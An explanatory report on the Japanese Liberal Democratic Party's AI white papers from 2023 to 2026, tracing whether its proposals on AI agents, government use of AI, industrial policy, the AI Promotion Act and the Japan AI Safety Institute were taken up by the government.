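# Japan's LDP AI Project Team and its AI White Paper 2025

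## What the 2025 paper is and how an LDP proposal becomes policy

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has governed Japan for most of the time since its founding in 1955, and since 2023 it has published a policy paper on artificial intelligence every spring. The party calls these white papers, a term Japanese readers usually associate with official government reports, but they are party proposals that list what a group of LDP politicians wants the ministries to do. The third appeared in spring 2025, the same season that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first general law on AI. The party has since claimed that its white papers became government policy. That claim is hard to check for the 2025 paper, partly because of how such papers are produced.

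### From a party hearing to a minister's desk

The LDP's Policy Research Council handles the party's policy work. The AI papers are drafted by a small group within one of the council's bodies, the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society. This group was at first the AI Project Team (formally the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs). It invites experts, companies and ministry officials to speak, and then drafts a text. The Policy Research Council approves the text, and party members take it to the prime minister or the minister concerned. After approval, according to the trade outlet CoinGeek, the LDP works with the relevant agencies to turn the proposal into policy. The procedure does not bind ministers, who decide what to do with the proposals they receive.

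A proposal from December 2025 shows how fast the route can be, taking 23 days from hearing to finished text. The group, by then called the AI and web3 Subcommittee, wanted a stronger Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the government-backed body that evaluates the safety of AI systems. According to the list of meetings annexed to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, and the Cabinet Office spoke on the subject on 26 November. A draft was on the agenda on 17 December. Two days later the party issued *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an "urgent proposal" with the Policy Research Council's name at the top.

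The same list shows that the government also brought its plans to the party. The Cabinet Office presented an outline of the AI Basic Plan on 23 October 2025 and a full draft on 10 December, so LDP members could see the plan and comment on it before the government adopted it later that month. If a party paper and a government plan agree, the idea may have started with the party, with officials who had briefed the party, or with an adviser to both. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, has advised both. The AI Project Team quoted him in its first paper, he chaired the government's AI Strategy Council in June 2025, and he briefed the party's subcommittee in February 2026.

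Companies also have plenty of access to the party. In the months before the 2026 paper, it heard from NTT, Google DeepMind, Sakana AI, Palantir and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. The programme for Amodei's session included Anthropic's market strategy in Japan. Some of these firms sell to governments, or would like to, so they have a commercial interest in a recommendation that the state use more AI.

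Outsiders see little of this. A group of "reverse mentors" attached to the party's own reform headquarters reviewed the digital headquarters in an undated set of proposals on its organisation and running, *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言*. They liked the quality of the experts and the fact that members could debate regardless of seniority. But they complained that the party published hardly any of the meeting materials and that nobody could see what became of the problems identified in meetings. They asked for a team to follow issues up and a secretariat to keep records. They accepted that some secrecy helps frank debate, but wanted degrees of it instead of a blanket rule. Without such follow-up, anyone who wants to know what happened to a recommendation has to work it out from government documents.

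### The AI Project Team and its first two papers

Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, initially chaired both the AI Project Team and a sister team on web3 (blockchain-based internet services). Takuya Hirai headed the digital headquarters above them. Both facts come from a May 2023 party news item circulated in English as *AI web3 White Paper* (2023). Taira was digital minister in spring 2025, and the programme for the conference session *AI & Blockchain* lists him as a former minister who chairs the AI and web3 Subcommittee. Hirai still led the headquarters in October 2026, when it held its first meeting, now named the AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合* that the guest was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who spoke about cyberattacks that use AI.

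The first paper dates from April 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the team handed it to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May. The LDP's summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), has five chapters, which call on Japan to write a new national AI strategy, build up its domestic capacity to develop AI, use AI thoroughly in public administration, encourage companies to use it, and find a new approach to regulation. The tone is urgent. Matsuo said that nearly all white-collar work was likely to be affected. The team was less definite about regulation. It listed the risks of plausible falsehoods and sophisticated fake information, noted that Europe and the United States were moving towards rules, and concluded that Japan should reconsider how far its position was from theirs.

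A year later, on 11 April 2024, the LDP released *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), a new strategy for "Stage II" with the subtitle goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. One half covers competitiveness, through wider use of AI, stronger research and better infrastructure, especially computing power. The other half covers safety, under which the team put governance, disinformation made with generative AI, and copyright. The team wanted to rely first on voluntary action by companies, combining soft law (guidelines and voluntary commitments) with a minimum of binding law. It also asked for new guidelines on AI in government offices that would specify how officials should handle confidential information.

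In the 2024 paper, the party also began to assess its own work. The team called the 2023 paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI, and in the slide version, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), it stated that most of the 2023 proposals had come about or were in progress. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because "in progress" can describe both a programme with a budget and staff and a committee that has met once, and the 2023 requests were so broad that some activity under each was likely anyway.

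### The 2025 paper and Digital Nippon 2025

Much less is certain about the third paper. Searches in Japanese found neither its text nor a reliable record of its exact title, date and chapters, or of who chaired the team that spring. This report therefore relies on three government documents from the same months: an overview of the February 2025 interim report on AI legislation, the Digital Agency's notice of a party proposal it received in May, and the minutes of an AI Strategy Council meeting in June. These are good evidence of when the government acted, but much weaker evidence of what the AI Project Team asked for.

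The proposal in the May notice was Digital Nippon 2025, which came from the same headquarters as the AI papers but belongs to an older series. The Digital Society Promotion Headquarters' *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023) traces the series back to 2010 and credits it with helping to bring about the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, a basic act on the use of public and private data, and the Digital Agency. Each edition covers digital policy as a whole. The full text of the 2023 edition, the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), is dated 16 May 2023 and describes what companies, citizens and public offices should gain from digitalisation by 2025. In 2023 the AI paper and Digital Nippon were separate documents, finished about a month apart.

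On 20 May 2025 the headquarters delivered the new edition to Taira. The Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) briefly reports that the party wanted a fresh start called "digitalisation 2.0", which would cover society as a whole and include data strategy, the implementation of AI, and training in digital skills. The notice does not specify which agency should do what, or whether Digital Nippon 2025 repeated the AI team's own recommendations or was only broadly consistent with them.

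Taira, the minister who accepted the proposal, had led the party's AI team two years earlier. If his agency then expanded its use of AI, he may have been following the party's advice or acting on views he already held.

### What came first in 2025

The order of events in the first half of 2025 settles several questions of credit before anyone looks at a single recommendation.

- July 2024: a government panel on AI legislation starts work under the AI Strategy Council. It met seven times, heard fifteen researchers, companies and others, and took public comments, according to the overview issued by the AI Strategy Council and its study group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会).
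- February 2025: the council completes the panel's interim report. It proposes a stronger central command for AI policy, a national basic plan, state guidelines in line with international principles, and powers for the government to gather information and advise companies.
- Between February and May 2025: the government submits the AI bill to the Diet. Minoru Kiuchi, the science and technology minister, said on 2 June that the bill built on the February report, as the minutes of the AI Strategy Council (ＡＩ戦略会議, 2025) record.
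- Spring 2025: the AI Project Team issues its third white paper.
- 20 May 2025: the party hands Digital Nippon 2025 to Taira.
- Late May 2025: the Diet enacts the bill. The month appears in the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026), a slide deck on AI in government.
- 4 June 2025: the Act comes into force, the date given by Nakayama (中山, 2025), in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*.

Even if the 2025 paper called for an AI law, a basic plan and a stronger command centre, their later creation would not show that the paper led to them. All three were in the government's February report, and the bill was already before parliament when the party published the paper, whatever the exact date that spring. At most, the paper could have supported the bill or influenced what officials did with the law once they had it.

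There is a fair case that the LDP's earlier work helped bring about the AI Promotion Act, but hardly any that its 2025 paper did. The party's 2024 paper, which called for soft law and a minimum of binding law, came out three months before the government's panel first met, and the party also drafted its own AI law that year. Ministries attend the party's hearings and see its ideas months before a white paper appears, so this earlier work may well have shaped the February report.

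### Four verdicts, and the party's own

Four verdicts are enough to sort what the government did.

- Already under way: the government had proposed, funded or begun the measure before the party's recommendation.
- Taken up: a government measure matches the recommendation and came after it.
- Taken up in part: a later measure covers some of the request, or does so on a smaller scale or with weaker force.
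- No sign found: no matching measure turns up in the public record.

"Taken up" means that a later government action matches a request in the paper. The paper may not have caused the action, because officials who brief the party may have given it plans they already had. "No sign found" does not mean that a ministry ignored the request, since ministries can act on requests without announcing it. This report counts a request that appears only in the 2024 or 2026 paper under that year, even if it seems likely that the team also made it in 2025.

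The LDP's own assessment is more generous. The subcommittee published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, the successor to the first three papers, on 19 May 2026, according to the date on the Japanese original. In the English edition, it wrote that the visions of "three editions" had been "reliably translated into real policy". It did not date those editions, but since there were papers in 2023 and 2024, the third is presumably the 2025 paper.

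As evidence, the party listed the creation of the AI Strategy Council, the large-scale purchase of computing power, Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process (an agreement among the G7 countries on principles for advanced AI), guidelines for businesses, and the AI Promotion Act. These are real achievements, and some resemble what the team asked for in 2023, but all of them can be explained without the 2025 paper. The Hiroshima process dates from 2023, the council was in place by July 2024, and the Act is based on the February report.

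Later in the same document, the subcommittee was less satisfied with the government's progress and asked for more than double the staff in the Cabinet Office unit that runs AI policy. It said the "previous White Paper" had called for a new national strategy and a body to coordinate AI policy across ministries, and that in 2026 the need was "even more pressing". If "previous" means the 2025 edition, this is one of the few indications of what it contained. But the reference is uncertain, because the wording is very close to the first chapter of the 2023 paper. The February 2025 report had also proposed both the strategy and the coordinating body.

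## The case for using and building more AI: agents, government offices and industry

The LDP's case for AI begins with Japan's shrinking workforce. In *デジタル行財政改革の今後の取組方針について* (2025), Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital administrative reform, presented figures showing that the population aged 15 to 64 is expected to fall by a quarter, from 74.2 million in 2022 to 55.4 million in 2050. The government expected a steeper drop in the public sector. In the draft of its June 2025 reform plan, *デジタル行財政改革 取りまとめ２０２５（案）* (2025), it projected that the sector would have about half its present workforce by 2040, when the number of elderly people peaks.

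In its 2026 paper, the Liberal Democratic Party argued that Japan stands to gain more from automation and remote operation than any other country because its shortages are so severe. The party also thinks Japan can build on the know-how of its factories, hospitals and care homes, which could become training data that foreign developers lack.

Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) cites a January 2025 study by Mizuho Research & Technologies, which found that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could together cut working time by an average of 17.2%. That would equal the labour of about 12 million people, or nearly two-thirds of the expected loss of working-age people by 2050. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because the hours saved have to be in jobs that are short of workers. A chatbot can shorten a bank's paperwork, but it cannot lift a patient or repair a bridge, and a surplus clerk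 cannot quickly become a nurse. The demographic argument is therefore strongest for robots and vehicles, which are harder to deploy than office software.

### Low use and low investment

The other half of the case is that Japan has been slow to adopt and invest in AI. The government's summary of the AI bill put private investment in AI at about $0.7 billion in 2023, twelfth in the world, and the share of individuals using generative AI at 9%. That share had risen to around 25% in fiscal 2024, according to the first draft of the AI Basic Plan, as described in a translated news report in thinknablog's *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割 政府の初基本計画案、全容判明* (2025). But the government conceded in the plan's July 2026 revision, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), that the gaps in both use and private investment between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025.

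Japan has much to gain from AI but has been slow to adopt it. The Cabinet Office's original *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (December 2025) attributes this to people not understanding AI's effects and risks well enough, and says that low use then holds back development too. Companies that use AI produce data and experience, which developers use to make better products, and these attract more users. If this is right, the state can start the cycle by using AI itself and by subsidising small firms. A sceptic would reply that firms short of workers already have good reason to buy labour-saving tools, so their hesitation may mean the tools save less labour than estimated. Neither plan has evidence to settle this.

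The goals of using AI and building it can also conflict. If Japanese offices mostly adopt American models, the country will spend more on foreign digital services, spending that the December plan aims to reduce. This is why the party and the government pursue the two goals together, and why a programme for civil servants also serves as industrial policy.

According to the Digital Agency's summary, Digital Nippon 2025 made a general call for a data strategy, the implementation of AI and digital training. The verdicts below are on whether the government has followed this call. They do not cover the AI white paper's recommendations on agents, government offices and industry, which remain unknown.

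### AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with little instruction along the way. A chatbot can explain how to apply for a permit, while an agent could fill in the form, send it and respond when the office asks for a missing document.

Agents have a small part in the December 2025 plan. The Cabinet Office named them as a new technology in the opening paragraph and included them in two measures. Under the first, ministries promote the development, testing and introduction of AI, "including AI agents and physical AI" (AI that operates robots and other machines), in fields ranging from health care and finance to shipbuilding and public transport. This measure is so broad that almost any project would satisfy it. Under the second, the Cabinet Office is only to study an "AI economic sphere" in which agents trade with one another.

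Seven months later, in its July 2026 revision, the Cabinet Office shifted its emphasis and put agentic AI at the core of its policy for wider use. It described systems that plan, act, check the results and revise, and linked a country's ability to deploy them to its economic and military strength. It wanted organisations to rethink how they work and make decisions on the assumption that AI is available, which it called "AI transformation" or AX. Its new concerns included unclear responsibility when an agent acts, effects on employment, and agents that find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own.

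The LDP's 2026 paper had come out eight weeks before, and declared on its first page that the era of agentic AI had begun. It shares many terms with the government's revised plan, including "AI sovereignty" and "vertical AI" (AI built for one industry or type of work), neither of which is in the December plan. The government may have taken this wording from the party, or the party from the government. The government was working on the revision by February 2026, and the Cabinet Office briefed the party on the AI part of its growth strategy on 22 April, the day before the subcommittee's session on compiling its paper. Any credit due to the party here belongs to the 2026 paper, not the AI White Paper 2025.

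The government has *taken up in part* the spring 2025 call for AI implementation where agents are concerned. It has made agents a priority and assigned ministries to promote them, but their use is still at an early stage, even in its own flagship service. The Liberal Democratic Party said "Government AI" was at the stage of tool adoption, with officials using AI in their existing work. It argued that the harder job was still to come, because Japanese law and procedure assume that a human applies, reviews, judges and bears responsibility.

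### Government offices

The record here is much better, though it starts with the guidelines that the LDP had requested in 2024. In May 2025 the government adopted rules for buying and using generative AI. Each ministry was to have a chief AI officer to oversee its use of the technology, and an advisory board would help ministries with advanced or risky uses. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* says the Digital Agency's preparatory work was meant to promote generative AI and manage its risks in tandem.

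These rules came after the 2024 request and match it, so they count as *taken up* for that year. They count as *already under way* for the spring 2025 proposals, because no ministry could draft and clear government-wide rules in the few days left in May.

The advisory board first met on 18 September 2025. According to the Digital Agency's briefing slides, the agenda covered other governments' rules for buying AI, Japanese local authorities' use of generative AI, a study group on civil liability, and examples from private companies. These are sensible topics for a board that has to judge unfamiliar projects, and they also suggest that the government was still learning a lot four months after adopting its rules.

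The largest programme is Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI service for national government staff. The agency introduced it among its own employees in May 2025. According to the agency, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered ministers on 19 December to open it to more than 100,000 staff from May 2026, the first of her seven instructions on AI. Four days later the cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan, which aimed to reach every central ministry employee, including those in regional branches. Managers were to take the lead, presumably because junior staff are unlikely to use a tool their superiors distrust.

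The ministries kept to the schedule. About 100,000 staff had access by 29 May 2026, according to Japan's Digital Agency (2026). From June the agency planned to add about 80,000 more, bringing the total to about 180,000. The new users would be staff at the defence, education, health and economy ministries, the regional tax offices and the nuclear regulator, along with the rest of the Supreme Court's staff.

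Gennai is a collection of several dozen AI applications. Digital Agency staff may enter information up to the middle of the government's three grades of confidentiality, and other ministries set their own limits. The agency has supplied data that a general chatbot may not handle well, such as the official gazette back to May 1947. It also runs a help desk and, separately, encourages staff to use the service. Through an open call, it selected domestic language models to offer alongside the others, which gives Japanese developers a large customer. The agency lists the growth of Japanese AI and more private investment among Gennai's purposes.

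The Cabinet Office wrote in July 2026 that 180,000 employees were advancing the deployment of AI through Gennai, on the largest scale in Japan's public sector. The Digital Agency's figure six weeks earlier was for staff who could use Gennai or would soon be able to. A count of accounts does not show how often staff use it, if at all, or whether offices answer citizens faster or make fewer mistakes.

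Such a count would be a poor guide for work like preparing answers to parliament. Officials write the answers that ministers give in the Diet, often at short notice, and much of the work is finding what the government has said before and staying consistent with it. Language models are well suited to writing a first draft of that sort, but not to choosing the government's position. An answer in the Diet commits the minister who gives it, so officials have to decide whether an old position still holds, whether the facts are right, and how much to promise. The December plan requires the government to keep the basis for decisions transparent when it uses AI. A tool that drafted these answers could be judged by whether an official could trace each sentence to its source, and whether checking the draft took less time than writing it would have.

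Gennai's expansion counts as *taken up* because it fits the party's call to put AI to use, and both the order and the rollout came after May 2025. But the service itself was already under way when the party made its request.

### Computing power, models, data and robots

The party's spring 2025 proposals had less left to start in industrial policy than in any other area. The 2024 paper had already called for data centres, improvements to ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI research, and a successor to Fugaku, the national flagship machine. In November 2024, half a year before Digital Nippon 2025, the cabinet promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030 as part of an economic package.

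By November 2025 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had organised its programmes in sequence from hardware to finished products. Its *AI政策の動向について* (2025) lists help with the cost of computing power, a test facility where developers can try advanced chips, and research on cooling data centres. Firms that build models for a particular industry could get computing power, help with data and access to a community of other developers. The December plan continued most of this. It would also make the state an early buyer of AI robots and support open models whose trained weights anyone can download. The verdict on computing power and models is *already under way*.

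The proposal's influence is harder to judge on data, because the party explicitly asked for a data strategy on 20 May. The government adopted a basic policy on data use on 13 June, with a central body for data strategy, common standards, and shared data spaces in priority fields. The Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2025 概要* (2025) also promised a bill for the next ordinary Diet session and an early amendment of the personal information law, which would change when developers need a person's consent to use their data for AI. The party's proposal could not have produced all this in 24 days, so this work was also *already under way*. In December the government was still aiming for "early submission" of the amendment.

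A lack of data also holds back robotics. The Liberal Democratic Party wrote in 2026 that China is mass-producing humanoid robots and cutting their price, while Japan is strong in industrial robots and precision parts but short of models and training data for robots. Recordings of skilled work exist, but they are scattered across companies that worry about trade secrets and privacy law, and subsidised computing power will not solve that problem. The government has since begun to plan by sector, and its interim strategy for vertical AI, *バーティカルＡＩ領域別戦略 中間とりまとめ*, has separate sections for manufacturing and shipbuilding. Support for physical AI in the December plan counts as *taken up in part* because it came after the party's general call for implementation, but the plan sets no budget or number of robots.

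According to the report that thinknablog translated, the draft plan of early December 2025 aimed to raise the share of people using generative AI to 50% and eventually 80%, and to attract ¥1 trillion of private investment. Japan's recorded private AI investment in 2023 was $0.7 billion, or about ¥100 billion at that year's exchange rates, so the draft implied roughly a tenfold increase if the two figures count the same things. The English translation of the plan that the cabinet adopted on 23 December includes neither target and contains only a promise of "appropriate benchmarks".

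On 19 December, Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, the minister in charge, to add investment targets and a public-private roadmap to the AI basic plan by the summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). The plan was therefore due for revision before the cabinet had adopted it. A working group discussed the investment target three times between early February and late March. The opening chapters of the July revision call for more spending on infrastructure such as data centres, but give no figure.

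The best figure for investment is a forecast. The Cabinet Office expects spending on data centres to triple from ¥0.4 trillion in 2024 to ¥1.2 trillion in 2029. The forecast comes from the research firm IDC Japan, which published it in April 2025, before the AI Promotion Act, Digital Nippon 2025 or the Basic Plan. If spending does triple, the government cannot take much credit, because IDC expected roughly that growth without any of them. It is also too early to judge the Basic Plan by Japan's widening gap with other countries, since the gap was measured in 2025 and the plan began in the last week of that year.

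### What counts as using AI

Miku Hirano, founder of the company Cinnamon AI, raised two objections in the government's growth strategy council that bear on these figures. The first is that the usage rate counts anyone who has ever tried AI. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe once in 2024 counts the same as an engineer who works with one all day. Such a rate can hardly fall, because people who stop using AI still count, and it will rise even if most people give up after a week. A government could reach a target of 80% on this measure without much change in how anyone works.

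Her point weakens the target more than the party's case. If only a quarter of people in fiscal 2024 had ever tried generative AI, the share using it regularly must have been lower, so the problem the party describes is worse than it looks from that figure. Whether Japan is also further behind other countries depends on whether their surveys count users in the same way.

Hirano's second objection is that "AI transformation" has no measurable definition, and the documents support her. In the December plan the term means using AI to change a company's products, operations and culture to gain a competitive advantage. By July it covered all organisations, including government offices, and meant rethinking decisions and work on the premise that AI will be used. The LDP's 2026 paper expands the abbreviation AX as "AI Transformation" in the first chapter and as "Agentic AI Transformation" in the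 chapter on government. None of these gives a ministry or firm a way to determine when it has been transformed, or to distinguish a transformed company from one that has only bought some licences and held a seminar.

The July plan partly answers this. The Cabinet Office commits to monitoring ministries' work continuously, making its status visible and comparing it with "the ideal form of AX". But nobody has defined that ideal, so the comparison can't measure anything. The party made a more useful suggestion in May 2026. It wanted a public dashboard of targets and results, and it wanted government contracts to include outcome measures such as shorter processing times and fewer returned applications. An office could record these two figures before and after it adopts an AI tool, so that readers could see whether the tool had helped.

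## Law and safety testing: how much should the state require?

Under the AI Promotion Act, the Japanese government can investigate and advise AI companies but cannot punish them for ignoring its advice. The LDP has supported both light and binding rules at different times. The government has also shifted, outlining an amendment with penalties eighteen months after the Diet passed the Act.

We don't know what the 2025 paper said about the bill or about J-AISI's role, staff and powers. The Digital Agency's notice of Digital Nippon 2025 mentions neither. The verdicts below therefore cover only party requests from 2024 and December 2025, not the paper.

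### Light law or binding duties

Supporters of a light law fear that regulation would slow Japan, which already lags in AI. In December 2024 the government's panel on AI legislation wanted legal rules only where voluntary action by companies "cannot be expected", the news agency Jiji reported. Existing laws would deal with many harms, since fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. Non-binding guidelines would cover much of the rest, and ministries can rewrite them faster than the Diet can amend a statute.

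Others want binding duties, at least for developers of the most capable models. A member of a government working group said in October 2026 that Japan may have reached the stage where binding law should require some disclosure, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞). The case for such duties is that a failure in a powerful model could harm people who never chose to use it, and a company competing with rivals has little reason to spend money protecting them.

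In February 2024, five volunteers from the working group of the LDP's AI Project Team, four lawyers and a professor, drafted an early proposal for a law on frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day. They noted in their slides that the G7's Hiroshima guidelines left each country to decide how to make companies comply. They also compared the EU, which had broadly agreed on fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with the United States, where the executive order of October 2023 bound federal agencies and set no penalties for private firms.

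The party's white paper of April 2024 built on this draft, and in it the AI Project Team proposed minimal binding law, only for very high-risk models. A month later the government's AI strategy team published a paper on AI regulation, with separate headings for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI and for companies that supply or use it. Both the party's February draft and the government's May paper recommended new rules for large models, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS. At the time, major new AI rules also seemed imminent in the United States and Europe.

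Nine months later the government chose the lighter approach. Its panel received 4,557 public comments on a draft report by the deadline of 23 January 2025, including 4,217 from individuals, according to the panel's secretariat. The panel finalized the report twelve days after the deadline, which left little time for the comments to change its direction. The Act that followed had no binding rules for frontier models. As of May 2025, there was no sign that the government had taken up the party's 2024 request for such rules.

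### How the Act works

The Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and every cabinet minister joins. The headquarters can ask ministries to cooperate. The government then adopts a basic plan for AI and issues guidelines on responsible conduct, in line with international norms. Companies have no legal duty to follow the guidelines.

Under Article 16, the state gathers information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed someone's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local policy. As Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes, neither article carries a penalty.

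Suppose a company's image generator keeps producing fake nude pictures of real people. Officials could ask the company how this happens and advise it to block such requests. If the company refused, officials would have to look for another law it had broken, or hope bad publicity changed its mind.

The Act also requires the government to review how the law is working as conditions change and to take any measures needed, which left room for stricter rules from the start. It came fully into force on 1 September 2025, and less than fourteen months later a working group was discussing how to revise it.

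The government gave public anxiety about AI as one reason for the bill. Its summary of the bill cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy KPMG, in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, compared with 67% in the United States, 65% in Germany and 56% in China. Only 13% in Japan thought people could use AI safely under existing rules and laws, while 74% in China did.

These figures do little to support an Act without enforceable duties, but they do not show that the public wanted strict rules either. Someone who thinks AI "needs regulation" may have had anything from guidelines to prison terms in mind. Few people in Japan used generative AI at the time, so most respondents probably had little experience with the systems that the debate is now mostly about.

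### J-AISI and the claim that the Act gave it a legal footing

J-AISI is older than the Act. Prime Minister Kishida called for it in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024 under Akiko Murakami, an executive at the insurance group SOMPO Holdings. According to the Cabinet Office, its job is to study safety standards, develop evaluation methods, and cooperate with foreign counterparts. Thirteen government bodies and five research institutes are connected with it.

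Much of its published work helps other people test AI. It has issued a guide on what to evaluate and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also leads joint testing in a network of safety institutes from ten countries. This is useful experience, but examining an unreleased model from a leading developer is harder because it requires access to the model, staff who understand it, and enough security to protect the developer's secrets.

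In its 2026 paper, the Liberal Democratic Party said the AI Promotion Act gave J-AISI's establishment a legal footing. The dates do not support this, because J-AISI had already been running for fifteen months when the Diet passed the Act. The government's summary of the bill covers the headquarters, the basic plan, guidelines, investigations and everyone's duties, but does not mention J-AISI.

The Act gave J-AISI more to do, though the institute already existed. Officials need technical help to write guidelines and investigate AI systems, and the Cabinet Office's summary of the December 2025 plan assigns J-AISI the role of evaluation base alongside those tasks.

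### The urgent proposal of December 2025

On 19 December 2025 the LDP's AI and web3 Subcommittee asked the government to overhaul the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). It wanted the world's AI developers to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. This would be voluntary, so J-AISI would have to become good enough for developers to want its opinion. It would at first work with other public agencies and private bodies, and later build its own capacity for technical evaluation. The subcommittee also wanted J-AISI to get better at evaluating cybersecurity, because both attackers and defenders were starting to use AI.

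The party used the British institute as its benchmark. It said J-AISI had 30 staff and called for 60, with people on loan from every ministry and salaries above the civil service scale. It also asked the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor and to provide stable operating grants together with the economy ministry, which suggests that J-AISI's funding was not secure from year to year. The party told the government to make proper use of the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, so some extra money was already available.

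By December 2025, the party thought J-AISI needed twice the staff, lacked the technical capacity to evaluate models by itself, and had yet to become the place where developers took unreleased models. The government also wanted a stronger institute. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of a meeting in autumn 2025, a speaker called for J-AISI to be strengthened faster and welcomed a cooperation memorandum between the institute and an AI company.

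| The party's request, December 2025 | What the government did afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen J-AISI | Had begun considering this in autumn 2025 | Already under way |
| Test frontier models before release | Made evaluating high-performance AI an aim in July 2026 | Taken up in part |
| Raise staff from 30 to 60 | Promised a stronger organisation in July 2026, with no staff number | Taken up in part |
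| Second staff from every ministry and pay experts more | No public measure | No sign found |
| Make the Cabinet Office joint supervisor, with stable grants | No public measure | No sign found |
| Consider hosting an early AI summit | Began arranging one with other countries | Taken up |

The December plan, which the cabinet adopted four days after the urgent proposal, included strengthening J-AISI. The party can take little credit for that, because the Cabinet Office had already shown the party a full draft of the plan. Officials then held three meetings on the subject in February and March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's discussion paper on revising the plan.

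The July 2026 revision went further by linking J-AISI to the law. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Takaichi said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the institute so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI. The link matters because J-AISI needs access to models as well as people who can test them, and hiring more staff would not oblige developers to provide that access.

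As far as the public record shows, J-AISI does not yet routinely test frontier models before release. In October 2026, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara was still ordering, in a statement to ministers, that it be strengthened "further". On 11 November, the working group still listed J-AISI's role as an open question.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's (J-AISI) place in government may be part of the difficulty. In a comparison of four jurisdictions, J-AISI noted that Britain put its institute inside a ministry to bring policy and technical decisions together. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and several ministries make policy, while J-AISI sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Joint supervision by the Cabinet Office might narrow that gap, although having two supervisors can also cause delays if the institute has to wait for both.

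### Do existing laws cover new harms?

The working group on the Act has seven members, including academics, lawyers and people from business. Some of them criticised Article 16 at their first meeting on 28 October. One noted that it applies once someone's rights have been infringed, and questioned whether the state could demand a report when there was only a risk of harm. Another said that laws for particular industries mostly regulate the use of AI, so nothing covers the development and testing of a model.

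Other members wanted to keep any new AI law narrow, arguing that privacy and industry laws can handle many problems. They also warned that companies may hold back if they cannot tell whether the rules apply to them.

These arguments concern different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a bank's model turns down good borrowers, the bank can be held responsible, and a regulator already supervises it. But a law that applies only after someone has been hurt comes too late if a model can help a novice make a chemical weapon.

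The Cabinet Office's draft for the second meeting, on 11 November, followed roughly this division. It reserved hard law for specified risks from AI above a certain level of capability. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else, so supporters of soft law would keep most of what they wanted.

Compensation is a separate problem. If an AI agent orders the wrong medicine for a clinic, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the company that set up the agent, or the clinic that failed to check the order. A government panel began talks on liability in November 2026 (*Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*, 2026). Clear liability would give companies a reason to be careful without inspections by a regulator. But it would work poorly for a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what any company could pay.

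### Do companies cooperate without compulsion?

Some companies cooperate voluntarily. At least one developer signed a memorandum with J-AISI in 2025, and NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent representatives to the working group's hearing on 11 November. But attending a hearing takes little effort and gives a company a chance to influence the law. A company has much more to lose by telling the state about a dangerous flaw in an unreleased product, and the voluntary system depends on that kind of cooperation.

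The Act's record so far is mixed. One member of the working group said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not others. CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*, a second-hand account, reports that an LDP panel complained in 2026 that the authorities struggled to act against companies that ignored requests for information or failed to deal with harmful outputs. The best evidence on this question would be a count of how many requests officials made and how many companies refused, but neither account includes one.

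Legal requirements also have limits. Members of the working group pointed out that a foreign developer with no office in Japan may ignore an order as easily as it ignores advice, which would leave only domestic firms burdened by the rules. They also raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose developer may be unknown. Binding duties would make the most difference for large companies that do business in Japan but would rather not share their test results.

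### The amendment of autumn 2026

Under the 11 November draft, companies with sufficiently capable AI would have to take safety measures against the specified risks and report to the government. The government could recommend improvements and, if necessary, order them, with penalties for disobeying. A week later the Cabinet Office presented an outline that named cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons as the targeted kinds of misuse. The outline covered foreign companies and limited penalties to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

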